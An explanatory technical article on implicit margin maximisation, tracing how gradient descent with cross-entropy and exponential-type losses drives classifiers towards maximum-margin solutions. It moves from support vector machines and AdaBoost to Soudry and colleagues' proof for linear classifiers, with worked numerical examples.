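# Implicit margin maximisation in neural networks: cross-entropy and exponential-type losses

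## What margins, classification losses and gradient descent are

Implicit margin maximisation is a tendency of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. If training continues after a classifier labels all of its training examples correctly, gradient descent tends to widen the gap between the classes. The width of that gap is called the margin, and the training objective includes no explicit term for it. Researchers study the effect partly because it may bear on the old question of why large networks do well on new data.

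A large network usually has more weights (the numbers that training adjusts) than training examples, so many different settings of the weights give zero training error. Sutherland (2024) observes in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, course notes from the University of British Columbia (UBC), that some of these settings are awful but gradient descent often arrives at a decent one. UBC's lecture slides *Implicit Regularization* (2021) give an extreme case, in which a network with one large hidden layer has settings that fit the training data perfectly but get every test example wrong. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random part of the data, avoids these settings, and test error keeps falling as the hidden layer grows.

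When several parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, the training algorithm determines which one is reached. Its tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others is usually called implicit bias, in contrast to an explicit penalty that a designer adds to the objective, such as one on large weights.

### Scores, boundaries and margins

A linear classifier uses a straight line to divide points of two classes, such as crosses and circles on a sheet of paper. It computes a score $w\cdot x$ for each input $x$, where $w$ is the vector of weights, and predicts "cross" (label $+1$) if the score is positive and "circle" (label $-1$) if it is negative. The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero. The data are separable if some line puts every training point on its correct side. For a network, the data are separable if some setting of its weights classifies every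 training point correctly.

Many lines may do the job, and they differ in how close they pass to the points. Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, ask the reader to compare a cross far from the line with one that nearly touches it. A slight tilt of the line would flip the answer for the near cross, while the far one would keep its label. The margin of an example puts a number on this. With two classes it is the label times the score,

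$$q_n = y_n\, w\cdot x_n,$$

which is positive exactly when the classifier is right. With more classes there is one score per class, and the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

A small example from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) has two crosses at $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$, and two circles at their mirror images through the origin, $(-0.5,-1.5)$ and $(-1.5,-0.5)$. The weights $w=(1,0)$ make the vertical axis the boundary and put all four points on the correct side, with margins of 0.5 and 1.5. Doubling the weights to $(2,0)$ doubles the margins to 1 and 3, but the boundary and all four classifications stay the same. Scaling up the weights can therefore make the raw margin as large as we like without improving the classifier.

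Dividing by the size of the weights fixes this. The normalised margin of a linear classifier is its smallest margin on the training set divided by $\|w\|$, the Euclidean length of $w$. It is 0.5 for $(1,0)$ and all its positive multiples. For $w=(1,1)$, whose boundary is the falling diagonal, all four margins are 2 and the length is $\sqrt2$, so the normalised margin is $\sqrt 2\approx 1.41$. The diagonal is the better line by this measure, which matches the picture.

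The normalised margin of a linear classifier is also a distance. Ng and Ma derive this by walking from a cross $x$ straight towards the boundary, in the direction opposite to $w$, for a distance $\gamma$. The walk ends on the boundary when $w\cdot(x-\gamma w/\|w\|)=0$, and solving for $\gamma$ gives $w\cdot x/\|w\|$. (Their names for the two quantities, common in textbooks, are functional margin for the raw number and geometric margin for the distance.)

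These formulas leave out the intercept, a constant added to the score, so the boundary always passes through the origin. Appending a 1 to every input restores the intercept. Soudry and colleagues point out that the intercept then counts towards the length of $w$, so the widest-margin boundary can differ slightly from the textbook one.

### Three losses, one family

Gradient descent needs a quantity that responds to small changes in the weights. The number of errors does not, since it stays flat until some point crosses the line. Training therefore lowers a loss, a smooth penalty that shrinks as the margin grows, summed over the training examples. Two of the losses here are functions of the margin alone:

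$$\ell_{\text{exp}}(q)=e^{-q},\qquad \ell_{\text{log}}(q)=\log(1+e^{-q}).$$

The first is the exponential loss and the second the logistic loss. Their values show where they agree:

| Margin $q$ | Exponential loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 148.4 | 5.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.00674 | 0.00672 |

The exponential and logistic losses are almost equal for an example classified correctly by a large margin. For a badly misclassified example, the exponential loss is much larger because it grows exponentially in $-q$, while the logistic loss grows only about as fast as $-q$.

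Most neural classifiers use cross-entropy. The network produces scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$ for $K$ classes, the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, and the loss is the negative log of the probability of the correct class $y$. Moving the minus sign inside the logarithm turns the fraction over, and dividing each term by $e^{s_y}$ gives

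$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{-(s_y-s_k)}\Big).$$

The 1 in the formula is the correct class's exponential term divided by itself. With two classes there is only one gap between scores, and the formula is the logistic loss of that gap. With more classes, the margin $q$ is the smallest gap, so the sum over the $K-1$ other classes lies between $e^{-q}$ and $(K-1)e^{-q}$. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) define $\tilde q$ as minus the logarithm of this sum, so cross-entropy is exactly the logistic loss at $\tilde q$. This smoothed margin is at most $\log(K-1)$ below the true one. For ten classes that bound is about 2.2, and because it is fixed, it matters less as the margins grow.

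The logistic loss, cross-entropy and the exponential loss are all exponential-type losses, meaning that they fall like $e^{-q}$ when the margin $q$ is large. Soudry and colleagues require that, beyond some margin, the negative slope $-\ell'(q)$ lies between two curves that both approach a multiple of $e^{-aq}$, for some positive constant $a$. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) lists all three as common losses with this kind of tail.

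Cross-entropy and the exponential loss belong to the same family. On separable data, gradient descent with small enough steps eventually makes every margin large and positive, where the two losses agree, and they lead to the same limit. They differ at small and negative margins, which matters when some examples stay misclassified, when labels are noisy, or when steps are so large that the loss sometimes rises.

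### Gradient descent without a finish line

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the total loss $\mathcal L$ fastest. With step size $\eta$, one step for a linear classifier is

$$w(t+1)=w(t)-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(w(t))=w(t)+\eta\sum_n \big(-\ell'(q_n)\big)\,y_n x_n .$$

Each example pushes $w$ in the direction of $y_n x_n$, with a strength equal to the steepness of the loss at its current margin $q$. This strength is $e^{-q}$ under the exponential loss and $1/(1+e^{q})$, which never exceeds 1, under the logistic loss. At margin −5 the strengths are 148 and 0.99, so a single mislabelled example can dominate a step under the exponential loss but not under the logistic loss. Many proofs replace the steps with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a continuous path with velocity $-\nabla\mathcal L$.

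With the squared loss, this procedure has somewhere to stop. If a linear regression problem has many exact solutions, gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm, as Soudry and colleagues recall. Exponential-type losses on separable data have no such resting place. The loss of every example is positive at any finite margin, so the total can approach zero but never reach it. There is no intermediate stopping point either, and the proof takes a few lines. Let $w_*$ be any weight vector that separates the data. Then

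$$w_*\cdot\nabla\mathcal L(w)=\sum_n \ell'(q_n)\,y_n\,w_*\cdot x_n .$$

Every $\ell'(q_n)$ is negative because the loss always slopes downwards, and every $y_n w_*\cdot x_n$ is positive because $w_*$ separates the data. The sum is therefore negative at every finite $w$, so the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step size on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen here only if all the margins go to infinity, so the weights grow without bound.

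How small the step size $\eta$ must be depends on the loss. For the logistic loss, the data determine an upper limit on $\eta$ that works from every starting point. The exponential loss curves more and more sharply as margins become more negative, so no single limit works for every starting point. Soudry and colleagues therefore require $\eta < 1/\mathcal L(w(0))$, where $\mathcal L(w(0))$ is the initial loss.

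Since $w$ has no limit, only its direction, $w/\|w\|$, can converge. The direction also fully determines the classifier's answers. Lengthening the weights along any direction that separates the data brings the loss towards zero, so the loss alone does not single out a direction. In the four-point example, the weights $(1,0)$ have a total exponential loss of 1.66, and $(10,0)$, with the same boundary, have 0.013. Weights of the same length, 10, along the diagonal have a loss of about 0.000003, several thousand times lower. This difference is suggestive, but it does not show where training goes, because a classifier could keep its first separating boundary and still bring its loss down to zero. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier turns towards the direction with the largest margin.

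### The hard-margin problem

To find that direction, one could search for the $w$ that maximises the smallest margin divided by $\|w\|$. Length is irrelevant to the ratio, so Ng and Ma use the freedom to rescale $w$ until the smallest margin is exactly 1. The ratio is then $1/\|w\|$, and making it large means making $\|w\|$ small:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\,w\cdot x_n\ge 1\ \text{ for every } n.$$

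This is the hard-margin problem, and the classifier that solves it is the hard-margin support vector machine. "Hard" means that every training example must satisfy its constraint. The largest possible normalised margin is $1/\|\hat w\|$. In the four-point example, $\hat w=(0.5,0.5)$ has length $1/\sqrt2$, so the maximum margin is $\sqrt2$, as before. For $K$ classes, each with its own weight vector, the problem is to minimise the sum of the vectors' squared lengths while ensuring that the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least 1 on each training example.

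A solution $\hat w$ must satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions: every example has a margin of at least 1; $\hat w$ is a sum of the vectors $y_n x_n$ with coefficients that are zero or positive; and a coefficient is positive only if that example's margin is exactly 1. Examples with a margin of exactly 1 are the support vectors. Here a quarter of $(0.5,1.5)$ plus a quarter of $(1.5,0.5)$ gives $(0.5,0.5)$, so the two crosses alone are enough to produce the solution. A point farther from the boundary has coefficient zero, and deleting it would not move the line. For linear classifiers, any $w$ that meets the KKT conditions is the true optimum because the problem is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deep networks do not have this guarantee.

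### Margins in deep networks

Doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles its scores. Many networks follow a similar rule with a higher power. Take a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero:

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\max(0,\,v_j\cdot x).$$

Multiplying all the weights $a_j$ and $v_j$ by $c>0$ multiplies the hidden values by $c$ and the output by $c^2$, because the output weights contribute a second factor of $c$. A network is homogeneous of degree $L$ if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Lyu and Li note that fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Adding a bias term to the output above would break homogeneity, because the bias would be multiplied by $c$ and the rest of the output by $c^2$.

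The normalised margin of such a network is its smallest training margin divided by $\|\theta\|^L$, where $\theta$ collects all the weights. The hard-margin problem is again to minimise $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ subject to every margin being at least 1. If $\hat\theta$ is a global minimum, the largest normalised margin is $1/\|\hat\theta\|^L$, which is the linear formula when $L=1$. But the margins are now complicated functions of the weights, and a KKT point need not be a global minimum, or even a local one.

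In a deep network, the normalised margin can also differ greatly from the input-space margin, which is the distance from a training input to the decision boundary. For example, the network $f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ takes a single number $x$ and returns it. Its four weights are each $1$ or $-1$, so $\|\theta\|^2=4$. A positive example at $x=1$ has margin 1 and normalised margin $1/4$, and lies at distance 1 from the boundary at zero. Multiplying the two first-layer weights by 10 and dividing the two output weights by 10 leaves the function and the distance unchanged, but raises $\|\theta\|^2$ to 200.02 and lowers the normalised margin to about 0.005.

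An example's margin still gives a lower bound on its distance from the boundary. When the input moves by one unit, the output of a fully connected ReLU network changes by at most the product of its layers' norms, which is never more than $\|\theta\|^L$. An example with margin $q$ must therefore lie at least $q/\|\theta\|^L$ from the boundary. Lyu and Li use this bound to connect margins with robustness, the resistance of a classifier to small changes in its input. A large normalised margin guarantees some distance from the boundary, but an example with a small one, as in the rescaled network, may be near or far.

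## 1995–2006: large margins in support vector machines and boosting

Researchers at first sought large margins deliberately. In the early 1990s Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues obtained curved decision boundaries from linear classifiers by expanding each input into a long list of features. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of the rule "answer $+1$ if $2x^5-5x^2+x>10$", which is not linear in $x$ but is linear in the six features $(1,x,x^2,x^3,x^4,x^5)$, with weights $(-10,1,-5,0,0,2)$. A typical application mapped 10,000 inputs of 100 numbers each into a space of a million dimensions, and a shortcut called the kernel method kept the computation manageable.

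With so many features, the training data are usually easy to separate, but many of the separating classifiers predict badly. Vapnik chose the one with the largest minimum margin. He justified this with a bound on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. If the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, linear classifiers with a minimum margin of at least $\theta$ have a VC dimension of at most about $1/\theta^2$, however many features there are.

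Real data are often not separable. The soft-margin version of the support vector machine therefore allows each example a shortfall $\xi_i$, at a price $\lambda$. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, write it as

$$\min_{w,\xi}\ \|w\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0 .$$

At the solution, the shortfall of an example with margin $q$ is $\max(0,1-q)$, known as the hinge loss. Unlike an exponential-type loss, it is exactly zero once the margin reaches 1. The objective favours large margins explicitly, through its $\|w\|^2$ term.

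Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, found a similar effect in neural networks. Earlier theory suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. Bartlett showed that if a large network has small weights and a small squared error on the training data, its performance on new data depends on the size of the weights rather than their number. The conference version, Bartlett (1996), states the rate. Take a network with $L$ layers of sigmoid units, which squash their input smoothly into a fixed range, and suppose that the absolute values of the weights at each unit add up to at most $A$. With $m$ training examples and $d$ inputs, the error rate on new data approaches an estimate computed from the training set at the rate

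$$(cA)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{(\log d)/m},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $c$ is a constant. The number of hidden units does not appear. But the exponent is 3 for two layers and 15 for five, so doubling $A$ multiplies the expression by 8 in the first case and by more than 30,000 in the second.

### AdaBoost and the exponential loss

Boosting combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The weak ones, called base classifiers, are often small decision trees that answer $+1$ or $-1$. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the mid-1990s, adds one base classifier per round and takes a weighted vote of them all:

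1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Find a base classifier $h_t$ with a low weighted error $\varepsilon_t$, the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give $h_t$ the vote $\alpha_t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$.
4. Multiply the weight of each example by $e^{-\alpha_t}$ if $h_t$ classified it correctly and by $e^{\alpha_t}$ if not. Rescale the weights to sum to 1 and go back to step 2.

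After some rounds the combined score is $F(x)=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t(x)$, and the factors from step 4 multiply to $e^{-yF(x)}$. The weight of an example is therefore proportional to its exponential loss. Suppose the next round adds $\alpha h$ to $F$. The examples that $h$ gets right hold a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the total loss, which shrinks by the factor $e^{-\alpha}$, and the rest grows by $e^{\alpha}$. The total loss changes by the factor

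$$Z=(1-\varepsilon)e^{-\alpha}+\varepsilon e^{\alpha}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the vote in step 3, and $Z$ becomes $2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$. A base classifier with a weighted error of 0.3 gets a vote of 0.42 and lowers the loss by 8%.

AdaBoost is thus coordinate descent on the exponential loss. Every possible base classifier is one coordinate of a very long weight vector, and each round changes a single coordinate by the amount that lowers the loss most. The margin that suits this picture is

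$$\frac{y\,F(x)}{\sum_t\alpha_t},$$

which lies between $-1$ and $1$. It is a normalised margin, but the divisor is the sum of the votes (the L1 norm) instead of the Euclidean length that the support vector machine uses.

### Test error that kept falling

Several researchers noticed in the mid-1990s that AdaBoost often kept improving after it had fitted its training data perfectly. Schapire and colleagues illustrate this by using AdaBoost to combine C4.5 decision trees on "letter", a data set with 26 classes. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, AdaBoost made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the combined classifier had more than two million tree nodes and a test error of 3.1%. In an earlier analysis, Freund and Schapire had predicted that test error would eventually rise with the number of trees.

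The margins did change during those rounds. After round 5, about 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5; after round 100, none did. The exponential loss explains why. An example with a margin of at most $\theta$ has a loss of at least $e^{-\theta\sum_t\alpha_t}$, so the share of such examples cannot exceed the average loss times $e^{\theta\sum_t\alpha_t}$. The average loss is the product of the factors $Z_t$, which gives

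$$\text{share with margin}\le\theta\ \ \le\ \prod_t 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t^{\,1-\theta}(1-\varepsilon_t)^{1+\theta}} .$$

If every base classifier beats random guessing by at least some fixed $g$, so that $\varepsilon_t\le\tfrac12-g$, this product shrinks exponentially for any $\theta<g$.

Schapire and colleagues then proved that large margins limit the error on new data. In the notation of Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, the bound is

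$$\Pr[\text{error}]\ \le\ \text{share with margin}\le\theta\ +\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln m\,\ln|\mathcal H|}{\theta^2 m}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{m}} .$$

The left side is the probability of misclassifying a new example from the same source as the training data. The first term on the right is computed from the training set. In the second, $c$ is a constant, $m$ is the number of training examples and $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of available base classifiers, so a larger set of base classifiers loosens the bound. The number of boosting rounds does not appear in either term. A higher threshold $\theta$ shrinks the second term but raises the first, because more training examples fall below it. The bound fails with probability at most $\delta$ over the draw of the training set. It holds for all votes and all thresholds at once, so one may choose $\theta$ after training.

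The proof approximates a vote with large margins, however many classifiers it combines, by a small vote. It draws $N$ base classifiers at random, with probabilities proportional to their votes, and averages their predictions. For an example with margin above $\theta$, the average has margin below $\theta/2$ with probability at most about $e^{-\theta^2N/8}$. There are at most $|\mathcal H|^N$ such averages, so their training and test errors all agree to within about $\sqrt{N\ln|\mathcal H|/m}$. Choosing $N$ near $\theta^{-2}\ln m$ balances the two errors.

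Voting alone does not ensure accurate predictions on new examples. Schapire and colleagues describe base classifiers that give one answer at a single point and the opposite answer everywhere else. A vote among about $2m$ classifiers, some of this kind and some constant, can fit any training set of $m$ examples but predicts very badly. Its margins are only of order $1/m$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee, which is consistent with its poor predictions.

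The bound was far too pessimistic for real data. It becomes meaningful with a million base classifiers only when the training set has tens of thousands of examples. Schapire and colleagues therefore offered it as a qualitative explanation of the learning curves, and suggested that other criteria might predict test error better.

### Breiman's objection and the reply

If every training example has a margin above $\theta$, the first term of the bound vanishes. Leo Breiman proved that in this case the square root can go too, which makes a small bound much smaller. This suggested that the minimum margin was the quantity to maximise. Breiman designed an algorithm, arc-gv, to do so. It follows the steps of AdaBoost but uses the vote

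$$\alpha_t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r_t}{1-r_t}-\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho_t}{1-\rho_t},$$

where $r_t=1-2\varepsilon_t$ is the edge of the base classifier, its advantage over guessing, and $\rho_t$ is the minimum margin so far. The first half is AdaBoost's own vote. The second half makes the steps shorter once all examples are on the correct side.

Breiman ran both algorithms with decision trees pruned to a fixed number of leaves, to keep the base classifiers equally complex. With 16 leaves, arc-gv produced higher margins across the whole training set but did worse on test data in almost every case. Breiman concluded in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999) that the margin explanation "is not complete".

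Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds on five data sets, averaging over ten random splits. They confirmed Breiman's finding and also measured the depth of the trees. Two trees with 16 leaves can differ greatly in depth, and a deep tree makes some predictions after a long chain of tests, which makes overfitting easier.

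| Data set | Tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Test error (%), AdaBoost / arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 7.86 / 9.71 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 2.46 / 3.04 |
| Ionosphere | 7.23 / 8.89 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 3.46 / 7.69 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 7.41 / 7.47 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 1.76 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.70 / 7.39 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 2.04 / 2.38 |
| Splice | 6.67 / 7.12 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 3.18 / 3.45 |

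The trees from arc-gv were deeper than AdaBoost's on all five data sets, and individually they overfitted more. On breast cancer, the average gap between a tree's test and training error was 4.1 percentage points for arc-gv and 3.5 for AdaBoost. The 1998 bound includes the complexity of the base classifiers, so higher margins from more complex trees do not contradict it.

However, depth does not explain all the results in the table. On the digits 1 and 7, the depths are nearly the same and the overfitting gaps are 2.0 and 1.9 points, but arc-gv's test error is almost twice AdaBoost's. The large difference on ionosphere comes from test sets of only 36 examples.

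Reyzin and Schapire also removed the difference in tree shape by using decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had the higher minimum margin on three of the five data sets, but AdaBoost had a much higher average margin on all five (0.27 against 0.07 on breast cancer). AdaBoost also had lower test error on four of the five, usually by a small amount. Limited to stumps, arc-gv raised the lowest margins by reducing the others.

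### The minimum margin and the whole distribution

A hypothetical example shows why this trade can be bad. Suppose one classifier has a margin of 0.1 on every training example, and another has a margin of 0.01 on 1% of the examples and 0.5 on the rest. The second classifier's minimum margin is ten times smaller. But with $\theta$ just below 0.5, the main part of the square root in the 1998 bound is a fifth of its value for the first classifier with $\theta$ just below 0.1, while the first term is 0.01 instead of 0. The second classifier therefore has the better guarantee unless the training set is enormous.

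Other experiments gave similar results. Schapire and colleagues report that Breiman, and separately Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans, had adjusted AdaBoost's combined classifier to maximise its minimum margin, and that this raised the test error more often than not. Grove and Schuurmans's method, LP-AdaBoost, only changes the votes of the base classifiers AdaBoost has already found, so deeper trees cannot explain the higher error. In 2011 Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved a sharper bound than Breiman's, based on a different summary of the margins called the "Emargin". In their experiments AdaBoost usually had a larger Emargin than LP-AdaBoost and a smaller test error.

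The theory of what margins alone can guarantee is now almost finished. For linear classifiers with unit-length weights and inputs in a ball of radius 1, let $p$ be the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. Larsen and Schalburg proved in February 2025 that, leaving out the terms in $\delta$,

$$\Pr[\text{error}]\le p+c\left(\sqrt{p\,\frac{\ln(e/p)}{\gamma^2 m}}+\frac{\ln(e\gamma^2 m)}{\gamma^2 m}\right).$$

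This matches a known lower bound up to the constant, so for some data distributions, some classifiers with these margins do err this often. When $p=0$, only the last term remains, and the guarantee depends on the minimum margin. Otherwise it also depends on the distribution of margins, through $p$. In November 2025 Larsen and Schalburg proved the corresponding result for votes over a finite set of base classifiers, where $\ln|\mathcal H|$ enters as an extra factor. For infinite sets, *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025) improved the best earlier bound, though a small gap remains.

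Because these bounds are tight, predicting AdaBoost's test error more precisely requires quantities other than the margins, the sample size and the size of the base class. *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) had already recommended looking for them.

### Does AdaBoost maximise the margin?

AdaBoost raises margins, but it need not reach the largest possible minimum margin. Whether it does depends on the size of its steps. Let $\rho^*$ be the maximum L1 margin, and suppose that each round picks the base classifier with the largest edge $r$. Then $r \ge \rho^*$ in every round, because the best possible vote has a margin of at least $\rho^*$ on every example, and so its average margin under AdaBoost's weights is also at least $\rho^*$. This average margin is a weighted average of the edges of the base classifiers in the vote, so the largest edge must be at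 least $\rho^*$ too.

A vote of size $\alpha$ multiplies the total loss by at most $e^{-\alpha r+\alpha^2/2}$, a standard inequality for quantities that take the values $\pm1$. No single example can have a loss above the total. If all votes have the same small size $\eta$, taking logarithms and dividing by the sum of the votes gives

$$\text{minimum margin}\ \ge\ \rho^*-\frac{\eta}{2}-\frac{\ln m}{\sum_t\alpha_t}.$$

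The last term vanishes as the number of rounds grows, so the margin ends up within $\eta/2$ of the maximum. AdaBoost's own vote $\alpha$ is close to $r$ when $r$ is small, so the term $\alpha^2/2$ cancels about half of $\alpha r$, and the argument guarantees only about half of the maximum margin. On some training sets, AdaBoost's margin stays below the maximum no matter how many rounds it runs.

### A vanishing penalty

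The link between exponential-type losses and margins does not depend on boosting. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, considered the weights that minimise a loss plus a penalty,

$$\hat w(\lambda)=\arg\min_w\ \sum_i\ell(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)+\lambda\|w\|,$$

and asked where their direction goes as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. On separable data it tends to the maximum-margin direction, for the exponential loss, the logistic loss and the hinge loss alike.

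For the exponential loss, the argument compares two directions with normalised margins $a$ and $b$, where $a>b$, with the weights in both scaled to length $R$. The first has a total loss of at most $m\,e^{-Ra}$, since every example has a margin of at least $Ra$. The second has a loss of at least $e^{-Rb}$ from its worst example alone. The first therefore has the lower loss once $R>\ln m/(a-b)$, and the penalty is the same for both because they have the same length. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the minimiser's length grows without limit, so every direction with less than the maximum margin eventually has a higher loss than the maximum-margin direction at the same length. In the four-point example, the horizontal direction has a normalised margin of 0.5 and the diagonal 1.41, so the diagonal is guaranteed to have the lower loss from a length of about 1.5 onwards. At positive margins, the logistic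 loss is between half the exponential loss and the full exponential loss, so the same argument works with $\ln 2m$ in place of $\ln m$.

The norm in the penalty determines which margin the limiting solution maximises. A Euclidean penalty leads to the support vector machine, and an L1 penalty to the margin of boosting. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, showed that boosting approximately minimises its loss under a bound on the L1 norm, and that more rounds relax this bound. Stopping early therefore acts like a stronger penalty. Their theorem describes the minimisers of penalised problems, but gradient descent often runs without a penalty, and a proof for that case came only in 2017.

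## 2017–2018: gradient descent finds the maximum margin in linear classifiers

Soudry and colleagues supplied the missing proof in late 2017. They considered a linear classifier, separable data and a loss with an exponential tail, and showed that after $t$ steps of plain gradient descent the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t).$$

Here $\hat w$ is the hard-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The residual $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set. The first term keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger than the residual, so the weights converge in direction to $\hat w$, the maximum-margin direction.

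The theorem requires a loss that is positive, decreases towards zero and has a slope that changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. The step size must be below $2/(\beta\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of training inputs, a measure of their overall size. For the logistic loss, $\beta$ is $1/4$, so the limit is $8/\sigma^2$. The exponential loss has no single $\beta$, so it needs the separate step-size limit given earlier. Gradient descent converges to the same direction from any starting point. In regression with the squared loss, by contrast, different starting points can lead to different exact solutions.

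### Why the weights turn

Write $z_n=y_nx_n$, so that the margin of example $n$ is $w\cdot z_n$. Under the exponential loss, one step adds

$$\eta\sum_n e^{-w\cdot z_n}z_n$$

to the weights. The loss has no finite minimum on separable data, so the weights grow without bound. Suppose for now that their direction settles down to some unit vector $u$. Late in training $w$ is then close to $g\,u$ for a large and growing length $g$, and example $n$ pushes with a strength of about $e^{-g\,u\cdot z_n}$.

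If $u\cdot z_n$ is 1 for one example and 1.5 for another, the first example's coefficient in the gradient is 148 times the second's when $g=10$, and about 22,000 times when $g=20$. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin matter, and every step is a positive combination of their vectors $z_n$. Because the weights grow without limit, these late steps outweigh the starting point and the early steps. The direction $u$ must therefore be a non-negative combination of the vectors $z_n$ with the smallest margin.

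If we rescale $u$ so that its smallest margin is exactly 1, every example has a margin of at least 1. The rescaled vector is a sum of the $z_n$ with non-negative coefficients $\alpha_n$, and a coefficient is positive only where the margin equals 1. These are the KKT conditions of the hard-margin problem. Because that problem is convex, only $\hat w$ satisfies them.

This argument takes for granted that the direction settles down at all. To prove that it does, Soudry and colleagues wrote down a path that the weights ought to follow and showed that the true weights never stray far from it. The path is $\hat w\log t+\tilde w$, where the fixed vector $\tilde w$ satisfies

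$$\eta\,e^{-\tilde w\cdot z_n}=\alpha_n\quad\text{for every support vector.}$$

On this path the margin of a support vector is $\log t+\tilde w\cdot z_n$, so its push, multiplied by the step size, is $\alpha_n/t$. The pushes of all the support vectors add up to $\hat w/t$, which is almost exactly how far the path moves in one step, since $\log(t+1)-\log t\approx 1/t$. The growth is logarithmic because at that rate the shrinking gradient steps match the movement of the path.

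Let $r(t)$ be the difference between the true weights and the path. A support vector with $s=r\cdot z_n$ changes the squared length of $r$ by about

$$\frac{2\alpha_n}{t}\,(e^{-s}-1)\,s$$

per step. The two factors $e^{-s}-1$ and $s$ always have opposite signs, so this quantity is never positive. Support vectors can only pull the weights back towards the path. Any other example has a margin of at least some $\theta>1$ under $\hat w$. Its contribution is at most proportional to $t^{-\theta}$, and such terms have a finite sum over all steps. The squared lengths of the steps themselves also have a finite sum. Together these facts keep $r(t)$ bounded. The logistic loss follows an exponential only approximately, which adds further error terms, but they too have a finite sum.

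### A worked example with two points

Take the points $(1,2)$ and $(1,-0.5)$, both with label $+1$. The hard-margin constraints are

$$w_1+2w_2\ge 1,\qquad w_1-0.5\,w_2\ge 1.$$

The vector $\hat w=(1,0)$ satisfies both with equality. It is also a positive combination of the two points,

$$0.2\,(1,2)+0.8\,(1,-0.5)=(1,0),$$

so it meets the KKT conditions with coefficients 0.2 and 0.8. These coefficients are called dual weights. For the logistic loss $\sigma^2=5$, and any constant step size below 1.6 satisfies the theorem.

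Gradient descent reaches this direction by balancing the two points' opposing effects on the second weight, $w_2$. Under the exponential loss, the first point pushes $w_2$ up with strength $2e^{-q_1}$ and the second pushes it down with strength $0.5e^{-q_2}$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their margins. The pushes cancel when $e^{-q_2}$ is four times $e^{-q_1}$, which is the ratio of the dual weights. The margins then differ by $\ln 4$. Their difference always equals $2.5\,w_2$, so $w_2$ settles at $\ln 4/2.5\approx 0.55$.

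Both points always increase the first weight, which grows like $\ln t$ plus a constant that depends on the step size. The angle between $w$ and $\hat w$ is therefore roughly $0.55/\ln t$ radians. The second point has the smaller margin, $w_1-0.28$, so the normalised margin is about $0.28/\ln t$ below its maximum of 1.

| Steps | Training loss, relative to step 1,000 | Angle to the limit | Shortfall in normalised margin |
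|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 1 | 4.60° | 4.0% |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-3}$ | 2.30° | 2.0% |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 1.15° | 1.0% |

Squaring the number of steps doubles $\ln t$ and so halves the error. Getting within one degree of the limit takes about 60 trillion steps, and getting within a tenth of a degree takes about $10^{138}$.

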